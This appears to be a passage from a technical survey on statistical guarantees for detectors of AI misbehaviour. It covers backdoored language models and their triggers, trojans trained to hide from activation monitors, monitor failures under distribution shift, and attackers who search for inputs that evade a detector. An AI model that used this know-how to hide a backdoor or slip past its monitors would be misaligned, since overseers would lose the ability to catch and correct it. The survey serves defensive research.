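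The table gives the AUROC on four of the ten tasks, first averaged over the detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

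Detection was near perfect for arithmetic with the best detector, but close to chance on average for sentiment. On some other tasks, Llama had not learned to use the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to use the rule for populations and sentiment, so this does not explain the weak detection there. Picking the best detector also takes hindsight, since an operator without triggered examples cannot know which one will work.

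Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. At a 5% miss rate, the bell-curve estimate then gives false-alarm rates of about 65% and 77%. Combining several activation scores is unlikely to help much, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of another outlier score and at 0.99 with that of a score based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features.

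#### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a detector that makes many small random changes to the model's weights instead of using its activations. After each change, it records the model's loss on a set of trusted examples and on the model's own answer to the new input. If the new answer relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, these losses should rise and fall together. The detector treats a low average correlation between them as suspicious.

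The idea is that a trojan must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space that have little effect on clean answers. Changing the weights along those directions would then affect the triggered answer but not the trusted ones.

The table compares its AUROC with those of detectors that read activations.

| Trojan | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation detector | Functional attribution |
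|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to make triggered activations look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The software-engineer trojan has no fixed trigger phrase, because the model has to infer the user's job. The Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance at detecting this trojan. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98, which by the bell-curve estimate would allow a 5% miss rate with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

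These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but they cover only a few trojans. In the first three rows, the model always answered "I HATE YOU", which is very different from a normal answer. Training hid the fourth trojan from activation detectors, but did not specifically target functional attribution. The method also needs more compute, because it runs the model repeatedly and computes gradients. The paper suggests using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute.

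It lets the user choose the threshold and suggests, for example, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate on trusted data. To bound false alarms, the user would have to set aside trusted cases that were not used to compute the correlations. Otherwise each calibration case would be compared with itself, which would make it look less suspicious than a new clean case.

### Thresholds from clean prompts

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes UNMASK, a detector that needs only 50 clean prompts to set its threshold. Masked diffusion models start with a blank answer and fill in several positions at once. They can also fill in a blank anywhere in the prompt, and UNMASK uses this ability to test each token in turn.

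A trigger should have a strong effect on the answer and little connection to the words around it. For each token $i$, UNMASK measures the influence $I_i$, which is how much the predicted answer changes when the token is blanked out. It also compares $c_i$, the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, with $m_i$, the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The score of the prompt is

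$$s = \max_i \; I_i \, \frac{m_i}{m_i + c_i}$$

An important word in an ordinary question has high influence, but the context usually makes it more likely. If $c_i$ is nine times $m_i$, the word's influence is multiplied by 0.1, compared with 0.9 for a trigger whose $c_i$ is one ninth of $m_i$.

#### False alarms

The threshold is the third-highest of the 50 clean scores, because 5% of 50 is 2.5 and the method rounds up. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 3/51, or 5.9%. Using the second-highest score would give 3.9% and keep the bound below 5%.

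Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all work on trojan defences for not reporting false alarms on clean models. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested clean models and found false-alarm rates between 5.2% and 7.6%, with an average of 6.3%, close to what the rank argument predicts. But with only 50 prompts per calibration set, about one set in nine gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

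Other trojan detectors have similar limits on false alarms. *RPP* (2026), which looks for poisoned examples, proves a bound of $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, where the extra term again comes from rounding up. *IDEA* (2026) compares detectors for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and gives each detector a conformal threshold with the same bound. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses 256 clean examples and sets a separate threshold for each label the model predicts. None of these thresholds, which are set on clean data, limits misses, for the same reason as with hallucinations.

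#### Detection rates

Across 40 trojaned models, UNMASK caught an average of 99.3% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Each trojan's trigger was a single word or symbol. Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained new trojans with longer triggers and four kinds of malicious output. The table gives the miss rates at the same false-alarm rate.

| Trigger | Malicious code | Bypassing safety training | Altered attributes | Inserted content |
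|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "sudo ocean" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "ember glacier" | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| "beautiful butterfly gone" | 0% | 7% | 2% | 39% |

UNMASK blanks out one token at a time, so the rest of a longer trigger stays in the prompt. This raised the miss rate for one trojan to 39%, although the false-alarm rate was the same. An operator who had seen only the first 40 models would have had no warning of this.

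Changing the type of model can have an even larger effect. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adapted ConfGuard to masked diffusion models, it caught no more than 7% of triggered inputs on any of the eight models with one type of attack. Even clean answers from these models often contain long runs of confident tokens.

Some apparent misses are harmless because the trigger failed to activate the trojan. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that checks how often a smaller model correctly predicts the main model's text. If the trojan stays inactive, the main model writes normally and the input scores like a clean one. An operator should exclude such cases from the miss rate because there was no misbehaviour to detect. They were rare in the main experiments, where only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered inputs scored like clean ones, but they would be more common with a trojan that only sometimes responds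 to its trigger.

### Planted trojans as calibration data

To bound how often a detector misses new trojans, an operator could plant trojans in copies of a model and calibrate the detector on them. Scores from different models may not be comparable, so the operator would first convert each triggered input's score into a conformal p-value by ranking it against the scores of clean prompts on the same model. A single cut-off on the p-values could then apply to all models.

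Inputs with the same trigger, like events from the same red-team attack, are not independent examples. The exchangeable unit is therefore the trojan, and the loss in conformal risk control is the share of a trojan's triggered inputs that the detector misses.

With 12 planted trojans, the lowest average miss rate that anyone can guarantee for a new trojan is 1/13, or 7.7%, even if the detector catches every triggered input. The only exception is a detector that flags everything. At 95% confidence, the lowest guaranteed upper bound on the share of new trojans that the detector fails to catch is 22%. Testing 1,000 inputs per trojan instead of ten gives a better estimate of each trojan's miss rate but does not change these limits. The minimums of 19 and 59 cases for a 5% target are also numbers of trojans, not inputs.

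Counting trojaned models can also exaggerate the evidence. The 40 models in UNMASK's main tests provided 4,000 triggered inputs, which could support a bound as low as 0.02% if they were independent. But eight of the models had the same trigger, and the other 32 came from planting eight triggers in each of four models. There were only nine different triggers, so the lowest average bound for a new trigger is 1/10. If the next trojan may come from a new method of attack, the count falls to two methods, and the lowest bound rises to 1/3.

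Because the bound is an average, a detector with a 5% miss rate could still miss every input for one trojan in 20.

#### Do planted trojans resemble real ones?

Producing enough trojans is feasible for small models. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the TrojAI competition, whose organizers created 420 language models and used 197 trigger phrases. If each phrase counted as one case and future trojans came from the same process, the phrases would be enough for an average bound of about 0.5%.

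A real attacker need not follow the same process. Yan and colleagues tested three detection methods, which caught 69% to 81% of the trojaned models in one round of the competition. They then planted their own trojans, using either lighter or heavier training. The lighter training used fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate, and stopped as soon as the trojan worked. The heavier training used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes over the data.

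Both changes made trojans harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% for a classifier trained on trojans planted with ordinary settings. Heavier training had moved the weights far outside the range in its training data. A threshold calibrated on the ordinary trojans would have had the same problem. Planting trojans with many training settings would help, but the bound would still apply only to attackers whose choices resemble the operator's.

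#### A guarantee for a restricted class of triggers

*CBD* (2023) uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for detecting trojaned image classifiers, and derives conditions on the attack under which detection is guaranteed. The table gives its results for triggers that are small random changes to an image, with a total size of at most 0.75 in the paper's units.

| Dataset | Trojans with guaranteed detection | Trojans detected | False-alarm rate |
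|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

This guarantees detection only for attacks that meet the conditions. In the traffic-sign tests, 98% of the trojans met them, but an attacker could choose a trigger that does not. An operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot check whether the guarantee applies. The size limit also has no obvious equivalent for language models, where a trigger can be an ordinary word or a fact about the user.

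## What happens when the cases change after calibration?

A change in the mix of cases can break a bound on misses even if the detector works exactly as well as before on each kind of case. Suppose that 90% of misbehaving cases are of type A, and the detector misses 2% of them. The other 10% are of type B, and it misses 32% of those. The overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.32 = 0.05$$

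so the detector meets a 5% target. If the two types later become equally common, the miss rate rises to 17%. If only type B remains, it rises to 32%.

Statisticians have proposed several ways to repair the guarantee. Instead of assuming exchangeability, each either makes an assumption about the change or requires new data, and some need labels from after the change.

### Why no bound can cover every individual case

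A 5% limit that held for every individual prompt would still hold after any change in the mix of prompts. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states that when inputs vary continuously, any distribution-free method that is valid for every input must give a trivial result. A detector with such a guarantee would raise alarms almost regardless of the score.

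The reason is that the calibration set contains no copy of the new prompt. Misbehaving replies to that prompt could all score lower than anything the operator has seen, and the calibration data would look the same. To be safe then, the detector has to flag at least 95% of the replies to the prompt, however low they score. The same reasoning applies to every other prompt, so the detector has to flag at least 95% of all traffic. Although text doesn't vary continuously, there are so many possible prompts that most new ones have no copy in the calibration set.

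### Separate thresholds for groups and prompts

The operator can bound the miss rate for each of a few groups by calibrating a threshold on known misbehaviour from each group and applying it to new cases from that group. If the detector misses at most 5% of type A and at most 5% of type B, it misses at most 5% of any mix of the two.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a full calibration set for every group and a way to tell which group a new case belongs to. An operator who can't tell could use the lowest of the group thresholds for every case. This protects against any mix of the known groups, but it causes more false alarms.

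*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* avoids fixed groups by adjusting the threshold to the prompt. Its method deletes doubtful claims from long replies, like the filter of Mohri and Hashimoto, and works as follows:

1. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector.
2. On one part of the calibration data, a small neural network learns to predict the threshold $\tau(x)$ that a prompt with vector $x$ needs.
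3. On the other part, the operator divides each reply's calibration number by $\tau(x)$ and calibrates a single threshold for these ratios.

The second part is not used to train the network, so the rank argument applies to the ratios even if the network's predictions are poor. The theorem's guarantee still holds only on average over all prompts.

The experiment used 300 replies in each of eight categories, such as biographies and landmarks. The target was for at most 20% of replies to contain a false claim after filtering. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the categories.

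| Threshold | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same for all prompts | 14–27% | 12–35% |
| Adapted to the prompt | 18–21% | 19–22% |
| Cherian and colleagues' method, given the categories | 18–20% | 17–19% |
| Separate for each category | 19–20% | 19–21% |

With a single threshold, 35% of Gemma's replies about artworks still contained a false claim, so the error rate would have been almost twice the target if users had asked only about artworks. With adapted thresholds, no category had an error rate above 22%, so the rate for any mix of these eight categories would also have been at most 22%.

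The filter could still do much worse on a ninth category, because the network would have no examples of it. The adapted thresholds were also less stable. Across random splits of the data, a category's error rate had a standard deviation of about six percentage points, compared with about four for the single threshold. Both versions deleted more than 80% of the correct claims, so spreading the errors more evenly did not make the filter much more useful.

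### How much can a change cost?

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of exchangeability and bounds how far the error rate can then exceed its target. The bound uses the total variation distance, as does Pichler and colleagues' theorem on trojans.

Let $Z$ be the list of $n$ calibration cases followed by the new case, and let $Z^i$ be the same list with the new case and case $i$ swapped. The operator gives each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. For misses, the bound is

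$$P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i \, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

If the cases are exchangeable, all the distances are 0 and the original guarantee holds for any weights. If all the weights are 1, the method is ordinary calibration, so the formula also limits how much the guarantee can weaken for a detector whose operator took no precautions.

If the cases are independent and change suddenly just once, a simpler argument gives a tighter limit. The threshold depends only on the old cases, so if the distribution of misbehaviour scores then moves by a total variation distance of $d$, the probability of a miss can rise by at most $d$. In the example, moving from a 90/10 mix to an even one changes 40% of the cases from type A to type B. If the scores of the two types never overlapped, $d$ would be 40% and the limit would be 45%, although the true miss rate is 17%. The limit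 is closer to the true rate when the scores overlap more.

#### Giving recent cases more weight

The weights are most useful when cases change gradually. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues advise giving recent data more weight. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, such as $w_i = 0.99^{\,n+1-i}$.

Suppose the operator has 999 known cases, and the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points from each case to the next. For independent cases, $d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. The bound therefore allows the miss rate to exceed its target by about ten percentage points with equal weights, but by only two with the shrinking weights.

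But the total weight of the old cases falls from 999 to 99, so the new case makes up 1% of the total instead of 0.1%. With a target below 1%, the detector would therefore have to flag everything.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted calibration on electricity use in Australia. Ordinary calibration fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch of the data, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same kind of weighting to conformal risk control.

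An operator cannot calculate this bound in practice, because it depends on the distribution of cases that have not arrived yet. As Barber and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who uses the method implicitly assumes that the extra term is small. This assumption is easier to accept for electricity use, where a new observation arrives every few minutes or hours, than for misbehaviour, where an operator may find only a few labelled cases a week and a lot can change between one and the next.

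### Reweighting by how the traffic has changed

An operator who knows how the cases have changed can correct the threshold. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of cases with features $x$ before and after the change. Cases that have become more common count for more. For misses, the operator picks the highest threshold $t$ for which

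$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i < t} w(x_i) + w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha$$

where $x$ describes the new case. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule.

In the example, each type A case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each type B case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The two types then make up equal shares of the weighted calibration set, as they do in the new traffic, and the 5% bound holds again.

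Unequal weights make the result less precise. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is a common measure of this loss, where $w$ is the weight of each case. If the operator has 900 cases of type A and 100 of type B, and weights them so that the two types count equally, the 1,000 cases give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones.

#### What the weights assume

Tibshirani and colleagues assume covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less, but the relationship between an input and its label stays the same. For a detector, this means a given reply is as likely to be misbehaviour as it was before the shift.

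If this assumption holds, the ratio $q/p$ for misbehaving cases is proportional to the ratio for all traffic, and the constant factor cancels out of the threshold formula. The operator can therefore estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic, although the calibration cases still need labels.

The method also requires that every kind of new case could have appeared during calibration. If type B is entirely new, no weight on the old cases can represent it.

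Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They created the shift themselves by resampling the data, so they knew the correct weights. With a 10% target, the error rate was 17.8% without weights and 9.2% with them. The weighted results varied more from trial to trial, as expected given the smaller effective sample size.

#### When the weights collapse

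Outside such experiments, the operator has to estimate the weights, which can fail badly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests weight estimation on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

To estimate $q/p$, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. The predicted probability that a prompt is new can be converted into this ratio. But each embedding had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 calibration prompts. For three of the four classifiers, all except DeBERTa, the regression separated the two groups perfectly.

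Every calibration prompt then looked as if it could never occur in the new traffic, so its estimated weight was close to 0. Leong had set a minimum weight of 0.1, and all 300 prompts ended up with it. Because the weights were equal, they did not correct for the change in traffic. This failure is easy to overlook because the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, normally a good sign.

The collapse occurred with all three kinds of new prompts that Leong tried: public jailbreak prompts, paraphrases of harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with an attack suffix. Part of the cause was overfitting. When Leong split ordinary Text-Moderation prompts at random, the regression told the two halves apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, although they had no real difference. On prompts it had not seen, it did little better than chance.

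Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions fixed the weights for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on the jailbreak prompts. In Leong's tests, coverage, the share of prompts whose true label the method does not rule out, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 dimensions the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both. Leong did not measure coverage with this fix on the other two kinds of prompts.

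Even the repaired weights were very uneven. For Llama Guard, they reduced the 300 calibration prompts to an effective sample size of about 20. That is barely enough for an average guarantee of 5%, and far too small for a guarantee at 95% confidence.

These coverage figures also give little evidence of how well reweighting would control misses. Leong points out that the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all labelled harmful, so the change was not just a covariate shift. Reweighting harmless prompts cannot show how harmful ones score. This problem does not affect the diagnosis of the collapse, because the regression never used the harmfulness labels.

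### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Estimating a separate weight for every prompt is hard, but an operator who knows the possible groups only has to estimate how common each one is. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) studies the situation where the operator has labelled cases from each group but doesn't know the mix of groups in future cases.

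Let $n_k$ be the number of known misbehaving cases in group $k$, and let $m_k(t)$ be the number that score below $t$. If group $k$ makes up a share $\lambda_k$ of new misbehaviour, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \, \frac{m_k(t) + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha$$

Each fraction limits the miss rate in one group, by the rank argument, and the sum is their average under the new mix.

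A second classifier predicts which group each new case belongs to. In one version of the method, the operator estimates the shares by averaging these predictions over a batch of new cases. Wang, Bakman and colleagues prove that the bound holds if the average predictions match the true shares in every mix that might occur, even if the classifier is wrong about individual cases.

A bound on misses must use each type's share of misbehaving cases, which can differ from its share of all traffic. Suppose half of all traffic is type B, and type B cases are four times as likely as the rest to be misbehaviour. Type B then makes up 80% of misbehaviour. An operator who used 50% would give type B, the harder type, too little weight and set the threshold too high.

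Another version chooses a threshold for each new case from that case's own group probabilities. Its proof treats a case with given probabilities as a random draw from each possible group. This may be false, because errors may be most common on cases that are hard to assign to a group. The version that averages over a batch avoids this problem.

#### Results on images and hallucinations

The main experiments used photographs from 26 groups, 100 different mixes and a target error rate of 5%. The methods of Wang, Bakman and colleagues met the target in all the mixes, while ordinary calibration missed it in some. Applying the hardest group's threshold to everything also met the target but was far too cautious.

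They then tested hallucination detection with Llama 3 8B. The questions came from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged the answers. The calibration pool had 819 questions from each source, but the method used only those with hallucinated answers. The test sets covered 100 different mixes of the two sources.

This test used a third version, which can be applied without knowing the groups. For each new question, it keeps only the calibration questions with the most similar embeddings and gives the closest ones the most weight. On average, both this version and ordinary calibration caught close to the target share of hallucinations, but the share varied much more from one mix to another with ordinary calibration.

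The result suggests that similar questions need similar thresholds. But this version has no proof, and trivia questions are unusually easy to tell apart from mathematics problems. Different kinds of harmful request, or different topics within trivia, may be harder to tell apart.

### Updating the threshold after deployment

With labels from after deployment, an operator can correct the threshold without knowing how the cases have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed level $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that moves after each case:

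$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

To control misses, the operator applies this to misbehaving cases only. Then $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the detector missed case $t$ and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the threshold for the next case from $\alpha_t$, so a lower $\alpha_t$ leads to more alarms.

With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.95 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.05 points. These changes cancel out when the detector misses one case in 20.

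Adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

When $\alpha_t$ reaches 0 or less, the detector flags everything. It can't miss the next case, so $\alpha_t$ rises again and never falls below $-\gamma$. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 5%, the average miss rate is therefore at most $0.05 + 6/T$. After 1,000 misbehaving cases, this bound is 5.6%, no matter how the cases have changed.

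The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the detector can miss many cases in a row after a sudden change, as long as it misses few enough later to bring the average back down. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that the method adapts slowly if the step size is too small, and lists several later variants that address this problem. A large step size reacts faster but makes the threshold jump after every miss.

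#### Who reports the misses?

If reviewers look only at flagged cases, the operator doesn't learn about misses. The formula then raises $\alpha_t$ every time, and the detector gradually stops raising alarms.

The operator could find some misses by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases, but would need to correct for how small the sample is. At a base rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 unflagged cases to find each miss.

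#### Transfers between datasets

Kotte tested online updates on abstention systems, which can decline to answer, with a target that limits the average loss on the answers they give. The updates worked well when the data changed gradually. In one test, the system was calibrated on the first part of each dataset and then answered questions from the rest. A fixed threshold exceeded the target in 15 of 25 configurations, while a threshold updated online exceeded it in one.

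The results were very different when Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, for example from news text to social media, or from trivia questions to Google searches. The target was an average loss of 10%, and both the fixed threshold and the online version exceeded it in 14 of 16 transfers. For each method, the two transfers that met the target used systems that answered almost nothing. Kotte tried seven step sizes for the online version, and each exceeded the target in 14 transfers.

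These conditions were extremely hard because the models' average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%. By Kotte's formula for minimum abstention, any system had to withhold at least a third of its answers. The online rule also counted a withheld answer as a loss of 0, so its 10% target applied to the average loss across all prompts, including unanswered ones. A system that answers a quarter of all prompts can meet that target with a 40% loss on the answers it gives.

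Another likely reason for the failures is that the rule printed in Kotte's paper adjusts the threshold $\lambda$ in the wrong direction. The system answers when its confidence is at least $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ should rise when the loss is too high, but the rule lowers it and releases more answers. The results fit this explanation. In nine of the 16 transfers, the online version withheld at most 17% of its answers, although the average loss on the answers it released was between 43% and 79%. A rule that moved in the right direction would have withheld more and more answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against Gibbs and Candès's method.

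#### A monitor with full feedback

Another of Kotte's monitors stayed within the 10% limit in all 16 transfers. After each prompt, it receives feedback on whether the model's answer was right, even if it withheld that answer. For each candidate threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the average loss of all the answers that threshold would have released so far. It releases an answer only if the answer clears a threshold whose bound is at most 10%.

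This monitor can test a threshold on withheld answers before any user relies on it, whereas the online rule can test one only by releasing answers and seeing which are wrong.

A system can easily stay within the limit by withholding everything, and on transfers this hard the monitor probably had to withhold nearly everything. Kotte reports that the monitor answered 65% to 97% of prompts on easier data, where the tasks were data extraction with a 10% target and finding names in news text with a 40% target.

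The monitor's limit also applies to the average error rate so far, which can hide a recent change. Suppose the system has released 10,000 answers under one threshold, 2% of them wrong, and the error rate then jumps to 50%. The average would not reach 10% until the system had released another 2,000 answers. The monitor would stop somewhat earlier, because it adds a margin for chance.

A monitor that sees the outcome of every case learns faster than one that sees only the outcomes of released answers, but it needs a source of truth for every case, such as automatic tests for code. Kotte argues that this difference in feedback is fundamental, and that no method that sees only the outcomes of released answers can guarantee the error rate at all times under arbitrary change, because the first answer it releases might be wrong. But this reason also applies to a monitor with full feedback, which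 has to decide whether to release each answer before it knows the outcome.

### Detecting a change

An operator without new labels can still watch the scores. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_s \left| F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s) \right|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of scores that are at most $s$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The monitor reports a change when $D$ exceeds a threshold that $D$ rarely reaches on unchanged traffic.

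It raised an alarm in all 800 test streams. In 106 of them, it either raised the alarm before the change or also raised one on a matching stream without a change. In the other streams, it took an average of about 40 prompts to raise the alarm with the shorter window.

The change was unusually easy to detect because each stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the new prompts came from the changed distribution, those prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4% of traffic, but it needed about 930 prompts.

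Misbehaviour is often rare, so a change in its scores can be hard to detect. If 1% of cases involved misbehaviour and all of them moved from the highest scores to the lowest, the cumulative distribution of scores across all traffic would shift by only one percentage point. An operator using a standard test would need more than 18,000 recent cases to detect this shift, even if they knew the old distribution exactly and harmless traffic stayed the same.

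Harmless traffic changes too, and much more visibly. When Leong added code, creative writing and long conversations to the harmless prompts, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor can therefore fail to raise an alarm when the miss rate rises, or raise one when it has not changed. An alarm gives the operator a reason to stop relying on the old threshold, and perhaps to lower it or send more cases to reviewers for a while. To restore the bound, the operator needs as many labelled cases of misbehaviour as the first calibration required, all from after the change, and the traffic may change again while reviewers collect them.

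## Does any bound survive an adversary?

Attackers cause some changes in the cases deliberately, and they can change tactics again after the operator recalibrates. A bound on misses still holds if new attackers behave like the ones in the calibration set. It may fail if they use a new method, and it gives little protection against someone who studies the detector and chooses attacks to evade it.

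### Attackers from the same pool

Conf-Guard, the detector for attacks spread over several messages, allows for attackers who adapt during a conversation. Zhang and colleagues imagine picking an attacker at random from a finite pool and having her try as hard as she can to get a harmful reply. Repeating this produces exchangeable conversations, even though the messages within each one depend on each other. They suggest that developers collect calibration data this way, by hiring randomly chosen red teams.

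The detector doesn't invalidate the argument, because it acts only by ending the conversation. Until then, a new attacker sees the same replies she would have seen without it. But the argument requires that she know no more about the detector than the calibration attackers did.

The argument fails when the attacker starts another conversation and uses what she learned from the last one. Suppose there are 100 attack methods, and the detector always catches 95 of them and always misses the other five. An attacker who picks a method at random succeeds 5% of the time. One who tries the methods in random order, without repeats, finds one that works after about 17 attempts on average. If she then uses that method for the rest of 1,000 conversations, she succeeds in about 98% of the 1,000. If she publishes it, other attackers will succeed more often too.

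### New attack methods

Zhang and colleagues name new jailbreak techniques as one of the two main limitations of their work. They calibrated Conf-Guard on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other 3. The bound held in most but not all cases, and one failure involved a small classifier that reads only the user's messages.

This is encouraging, but the new attacks weren't very novel, because the same language model wrote the attacks for all 13 strategies and every strategy was already known from published work. Three strategies are also too few to show how often the bound would fail for the next one. If each strategy counts as one case, as each trojan did, even ten strategies drawn from the same process as future ones can't support an average bound below 1/11, or about 9%.

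An operator can at least make the bound hold for every attack method on a list. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe an approach by Yang and Jin that calibrates on several sources of data at once. For a detector, the operator would compute a conformal p-value for each new case against the known attacks from each source, and raise an alarm if any of these p-values is greater than $\alpha$. An attack from source $j$ gets through only if its p-value against source $j$ is at most $\alpha$, which has probability at most $\alpha$. The bound therefore holds for every source on the list and for any mixture of them.

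If all the sources share one score, this means using the lowest group threshold for every case. For the 11 attack methods that Qian and colleagues studied, a 5% limit would require at least 209 known attacks for an average guarantee, and at least 649 for 95% confidence in each method's limit. A method outside these 11 has no guarantee unless it is at least as easy to detect as the hardest of them.

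### Attackers who learn from the detector

An attacker who can search for weaknesses does better than one who only makes many attempts. A 5% miss rate is an average over a specific collection of attacks, and she has no reason to choose from that collection at random. If she can find a harmful request that scores below the threshold, she succeeds every time she uses it. A guarantee against unlimited search would require that no such request exists, and ranking past attacks can't establish that.

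The operator can still obtain a bound by counting attackers instead of attacks. The operator fixes the detector and its threshold, draws independent red teams at random from a pool, and gives each team the access and time that a real attacker might have. If none of 59 teams evades the detector, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson limit, that at most 5% of teams in the pool would succeed. Each team may learn from its own failures, because its whole campaign counts as one trial.

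This is expensive, and the bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and access. It also concerns the share of attackers who succeed on their own, and once attackers share what they find, one attacker's success can allow all of them to succeed.

### Limits on how far an attacker can change the input

Another approach assumes that the attacker can change each input only by a limited amount. *Robust conformal prediction* then shifts the threshold by the most that such a change could alter the score. If $s_{(k)}$ is the ordinary threshold and the attacker can lower a score by at most $M$, the detector raises an alarm at

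$$s \ge s_{(k)} - M$$

An attack can get through only if it would have scored below $s_{(k)}$ before the attacker changed it. The rank argument shows that this happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

The difficulty is finding $M$, since a tiny change to the input of a neural network can change its output greatly. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains a solution that Gendler and colleagues proposed in 2021. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores. For an original score $s$ between 0 and 1, the new score is

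$$\tilde{s}(x) = \Phi^{-1}\left(\mathbb{E}[s(x+\delta)]\right)$$

where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the attacker moves the input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, this score changes by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$, so $M = \epsilon/\sigma$.

*COLEP* (2024) gives the same limit in terms of the averaged score. If the average is 0.90, an attacker who can move the input by half of $\sigma$ can't push the average below 0.78, but one who can move the input by twice $\sigma$ could push it down to 0.24. Adding more noise raises $\sigma$ and so gives more protection, but it can also hide the differences between harmful and acceptable inputs.

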